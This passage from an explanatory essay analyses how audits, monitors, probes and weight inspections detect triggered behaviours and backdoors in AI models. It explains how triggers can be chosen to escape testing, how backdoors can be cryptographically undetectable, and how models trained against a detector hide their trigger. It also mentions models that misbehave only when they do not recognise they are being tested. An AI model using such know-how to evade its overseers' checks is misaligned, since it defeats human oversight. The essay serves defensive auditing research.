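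For an unwanted product recommendation or an odd habit of speech, 111 occurrences are a nuisance, and checking 1% is plenty. Insecure code is more serious, but the company may be able to search its records and warn affected users before anyone exploits the flaw, provided it keeps those records and users can still replace the code. Monitoring at 1% is a poor safeguard against a model that encourages violence, since one of the first 110 users might act on the advice. It is also a poor safeguard against an agent that uploads passwords or deletes files, since the damage may be complete within seconds.

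Releasing a new version in stages reduces the harm without requiring more grading. Suppose the company uses the new version for a random 1% of its traffic and checks every output, instead of using it for all traffic and checking 1%. It still grades 10,000 outputs a day and, in the running example, still takes 1.6 days on average to detect the behaviour. But by then the behaviour has occurred only 1.1 times on average, instead of 111. The first stage has to last about five days for a 95% chance of detection, and longer for rarer triggers. The 1% must also include every kind of user who will receive the model later, or the trigger may first appear in the full release.

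To prevent irreversible harm, the grader has to act before an output takes effect. If the company holds back every response until the grader has passed it, an average of 0.11 harmful outputs get through before the grader stops the first one. This delays responses for every user and, at a specificity of 0.999, wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. Harmful outputs that the grader doesn't recognise still get through.

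## Triggers designed to escape testing

The calculations so far assume that the audit does not affect which triggers exist. But an attacker who knows how auditors work can choose a trigger the auditors are likely to miss. Repeated testing can also favour such triggers without anyone intending it, as it has favoured hard-to-detect variants of some infections.

### Infections that spread because tests missed them

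In 2006, recorded chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Halland fell unexpectedly by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how two researchers retested samples with a test for a different gene, and 13% were positive only on that test. A variant of the bacterium had lost a short piece of DNA containing the only sequence that two widely used tests could recognise.

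People infected with the variant tested negative, received no treatment and passed it on. It probably emerged between 2000 and 2002, according to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, and by the time it was discovered it caused up to 64% of cases in some areas. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) found it across the country, whichever test local laboratories used. The manufacturers redesigned both tests to detect a second sequence as well.

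Some malaria parasites also escape the most widely used rapid tests, which detect a protein called HRP2, because they have lost the gene for it. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* reports that 40 of 47 countries surveyed had found parasites lacking this gene or a closely related one. In the worst-affected places, up to 80% of results were false negatives. Patients who test positive receive drugs that kill the detectable parasites, so the undetectable ones become a larger share of those that remain. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that the related protein, HRP3, can turn the test positive on its own, so parasites lacking both genes are the most likely to escape detection.

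Testing does not fully explain the spread of these parasites. They were already common in Peru between 2003 and 2008, when hardly anyone there used the tests. In Kenya they were rare before and after a nationwide rollout of the tests. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* found that none of 21 infections missed by the HRP2 test there lacked the HRP2 gene. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to change tests once more than 5% of infections escape detection because of missing genes, according to the US Military Health System (2023). WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition* states that only some countries in South America and the Horn of Africa have reached that threshold.

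### Training a model until it passes

A company creates similar pressure if it retrains a model whenever an audit finds a problem and releases the first version that passes. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 candidate versions have no triggered behaviour, 300 have one whose trigger is in the sampling frame, and 100 have one whose trigger is outside it. An audit with 95% sensitivity to triggers in the frame passes all of the 600, 15 of the 300 and all of the 100. Only 16% of the versions that pass have a triggered behaviour, compared with 40% of all candidates, but the share of those behaviours with triggers outside the frame rises from 25% to 87%.

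The pressure to escape testing is weaker than it is for disease, because a missed trigger does not multiply as a missed infection does. The pressure grows if the company trains the model on outputs the audit flagged, since that training acts directly on what the auditor can see. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which adversarial training meant to remove a planted behaviour could hide it instead.

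In Halland, the first sign of the problem was a fall in recorded cases, which looked like success. A fall in flagged outputs from one model version to the next could be equally misleading. The Swedish researchers found the cause by using a test with a different target, and a company can prepare for the same problem by keeping a second audit with its own inputs and grader. The company should not use that audit to train models or choose between versions, or it will start to exert the same selection pressure as the first.

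### The limit for random sampling

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava, examines how badly an auditor can misjudge a model whose trigger is rare in tests but common in use. The table lists what the paper's symbols mean.

| Symbol in the paper | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| ε | Trigger frequency in the sampling frame |
| δ | Trigger frequency in real use |
| m | Number of inputs tested |
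| L | Extra harm per triggered input, from 0 to 1 (equal to the firing rate, f, if each harmful output counts as 1 and none occur without the trigger) |

For an auditor who draws inputs at random from the frame, the worst-case average error in the estimated rate of harm is at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof compares a safe model with one that shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and otherwise gives the same outputs. If the sample contains no triggered input, the two audits look identical, so the auditor has to give both models the same estimate. The true rates of harm are 0 and δL, so whatever the estimate, the errors for the two models add up to at least δL and average at least δL / 2. The chance that the sample contains no trigger is (1 − ε)^m, as in the detection formula. Multiplying this chance by δL / 2 gives a bound of (δL / 2)(1 − ε)^m, which is twice the published bound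 because Srivastava's proof includes a looser step.

Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million test inputs and 10% of real ones, with a firing rate of 0.7, so the true rate of harm is 7%. After 10,000 clean outputs, the chance that the sample contained no trigger is still 99%, and the bound on the error is 1.7 percentage points. If the trigger appeared in 1 in 10,000 inputs in both testing and use, the bound would be only 0.0006 percentage points, because the behaviour would be rare in use as well.

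The theorem therefore matters most when the frame does not match real use. This can happen by accident, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car tested with little snow and sold to someone in a snowy region. An attacker can also create the mismatch on purpose by choosing a trigger that test sets rarely contain. A model that misbehaves only when it does not recognise that it is being tested has such a trigger. The theorem also assumes that nothing leaks onto untriggered inputs, so an auditor can do better if something does leak.

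### When clever searching gains nothing

A second theorem covers an auditor who chooses each input in light of earlier outputs. In this construction, a random-looking rule gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger is present if the number is below ε. The numbers for the inputs already tested reveal nothing about the next one. Every new input therefore has the same chance, ε, of containing the trigger, however the auditor chooses it. The worst-case average error is at least

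(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

This formula does not include δ, the trigger frequency in real use. A trigger scattered at random is on average equally common in every population, so the attacker cannot make it rare in tests and common in use. With ε = 0.0001, L = 0.7 and 1,000 tests, the bound is only 0.0016 percentage points. A large enough sample of different inputs, of any kind, also remains as effective as before.

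The bound depends on the trigger having no structure, meaning that no input offers a clue about any other. Most triggers an attacker would want have structure. For example, the extreme supporters of one politician in the secret-loyalty audit resemble each other, and the behaviour can also appear with other people who resemble them.

Randomness also hinders the attacker. If an auditor can learn nothing about the next input from all the results of an audit, a model trained on the same number of examples would learn nothing about inputs outside its training data. The attacker would need more training examples than the auditor has tests, or would have to put the rule into the model without training.

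### Triggers that need a secret key

An attacker with a secret key can make a trigger rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava's third result relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse without the key. The trigger is present when two parts of an input match under this function. Random test inputs almost never match, but the attacker can use the key to make every input in real use match. If the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no auditor with realistic computing power can find the trigger by testing inputs.

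The proof holds only if the auditor cannot calculate the function, even in the easy direction. Otherwise the auditor could choose one part of the input, calculate the other and produce the trigger at the first attempt. The model has to calculate the function to recognise its trigger, so an auditor with access to the weights might be able to extract the function. The construction also needs someone to insert matching text during real use, so it models sabotage rather than accidents.

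Digital signatures avoid the need to keep the function secret, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a key can produce one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to construct a backdoor, which is a triggered behaviour that someone has planted. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans, and the firm can later get any application approved by slightly changing its details. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it cannot feasibly find an application on which the tampered model and an honest one would differ. Seeing some of the altered applications would not help it produce another.

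Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These constructions apply to simple networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one of the constructions, someone without the key can do better than the person who has it.

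Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and showed that the tampered and honest weights can be so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The result applies only to networks that meet restrictive conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. That could defeat an image-recognition system, but it is very different from making a chatbot encourage violence.

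These results suggest that even a very thorough inspection may miss a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on detection, such as verifying that the firm trained the model honestly, using random numbers it did not choose. Adding noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training is less reliable, because the paper's signature-based backdoors can survive it.

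### What poisoned training data can install

The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to a model's training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method cannot produce a trigger with cryptographic protection if the model gets the trigger rule only from labels marking which examples should set off the behaviour. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the training process must learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same process.

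Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacked models distinguished triggered from untriggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups did no better than guessing. The attacked models had partly memorised their training examples, but this did not help them with new lists.

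The defender in the proof has examples of the trigger, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not. In these experiments, half of the lists contained the trigger. Kaneko also tried generating examples from the attacked model with an existing search method. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two fixed strings, but usually failed when the trigger required ten strings together. The search also required knowing the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce.

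The result therefore helps most after the first detection. An auditor who has confirmed one harmful output can test variations of the input, label the results and try to learn the rule. Until then, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on a sample containing the trigger.

### Traces in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from. For each token, it calculates how strongly the change in the early layers acts on that token. If the model was trained to respond to a particular word, the change should act unusually strongly on that word. The method needs no input containing the trigger, so the trigger's rarity does not hinder it.

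The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated harmless models ranked the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score exceeded its usual value in several clean models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked highest of 49,152 by this measure.

The top token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were small models of two kinds with about 360 million parameters each. This supports a success rate of at least 81% at 95% confidence. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and counting phrases instead of models lowers the bound to 61%.

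The same score can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from a group of clean models that the method had not used for calibration. But two of six other clean models exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. They had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Rescaling the changes in each model to a common size removed both false alarms without losing any detections. Even so, no false alarms in six models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and an outside auditor may not know how the developer trained a model.

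An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low, the method did not identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The tests used fixed phrases as triggers, and the largest model had half a billion parameters. If the trigger is a situation, such as a user expressing extreme political views, there may be no single word for the method to find.

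### Traces in the training data

A developer can also search the training data for examples that teach the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger diluted their secret-loyalty training data with ordinary conversations, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random transcripts from each mixture for concerning content. The table shows how many received the highest rating.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Poisoned, highest rating | Harmless, highest rating | Share of flags that were correct |
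|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The counts are too small to measure the trend precisely, but it is expected given the monitor's rate of false alarms. Over the three samples, the monitor flagged about 41% of the expected number of poisoned transcripts and 2.2% of the harmless ones. If those rates stayed the same and only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

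The monitor still did far better than the black-box audits, which found nothing without the politician's name. The relevant frequency here is the poisoned share of the training data, and the attacker cannot cut the number of poisoned examples below what the model needs to learn the behaviour. The secret loyalty needed tens of thousands of examples, while a comparable model learned a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000. The developer can also check the whole training set instead of a sample, because it is finite.

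Simple backdoors in very large training sets are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a collection of 100 million documents, a monitor with the error rates above would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with 2.2 million harmless ones.

The transcripts in this test openly encouraged extreme action, but other studies suggest that attackers can write poisoned training data that looks harmless enough to pass inspection. Auditors outside the company seldom have access to the training data in any case.

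### Whether internal probes escape the rarity problem

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes an input. Srivastava argues that a probe for the trigger condition avoids the problem of rare triggers, leaving the probe's accuracy as the main difficulty. The paper gives a number of inputs that is enough to estimate the rate of harm to within ε_R, with a probability of failure of at most η:

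n = 18 / (γ²ε_R²) · ln(12 / η)

Here γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same quantity as J for a grader. The estimate of trigger frequency uses the Rogan–Gladen correction. The formula does not include the trigger frequency, but an auditor who wants to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero needs a tolerance about that small. With that tolerance, a perfect probe and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a sample size of 9.9 billion inputs. An ordinary random sample needs only 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

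The number is so high mainly because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no result can have. That is 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss. An event that happens once in 10,000 times has a variance of about 1/10,000, which is 2,500 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, σ². To estimate a frequency to within t, it gives

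n = (2σ² + 2t / 3) · ln(2 / η) / t²

With σ² and t both equal to 0.0001, the answer is about 98,000. The table compares the calculations for a trigger frequency of 1 in 10,000. All rows but the first assume that the behaviour never occurs without its trigger and count only the inputs needed to estimate the trigger frequency.

| Calculation | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Srivastava's formula, perfect probe | 9.9 billion |
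| Hoeffding's inequality, perfect probe | 184 million |
| Bernstein's inequality, perfect probe | 98,000 |
| Normal approximation, perfect probe | 38,000 |
| Normal approximation, probe with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.999 | 520,000 |

The first two rows differ because the proof divides the tolerance among three estimates and requires its estimate of the rate of harm on triggered inputs to be as precise as the final answer, although an error in that rate affects that answer only in proportion to the trigger frequency.

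With a realistic variance and a tolerance equal to the trigger frequency, the number of inputs needed is roughly proportional to 1/π, as in an ordinary audit, so rare triggers still require large samples. A probe can respond to a trigger only if the auditor runs an input that contains it, but it may recognise the trigger even when the model behaves normally or the grader misses the harmful output. In the running example, a perfect probe would reduce the sample from 47,600 to about 30,000.

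In the theorem, the auditor with a probe also has inputs from real use, which the random sampler lacked. Those inputs would solve the problem of a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, even without the probe. An auditor also has to build the probe before knowing the trigger. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which simple probes detected one family of planted backdoors, but it remains open whether such probes would work on models trained to deceive.

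### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

After release, a defender can examine each input as it arrives instead of searching for the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker alters a function so that it gives the wrong answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while keeping wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of the function and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

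One strategy is to learn from the function's answers to random inputs, predict its answer to a new input and raise an alarm if the actual answer differs. A rare trigger helps the defender because fewer of the random examples contain altered answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can produce.

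The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only triggers much rarer than one in a billion. The strategy could also require too much computation to be practical. Christiano and colleagues found a fast defence for decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, when all inputs are equally likely. For general programs, they proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence always works.
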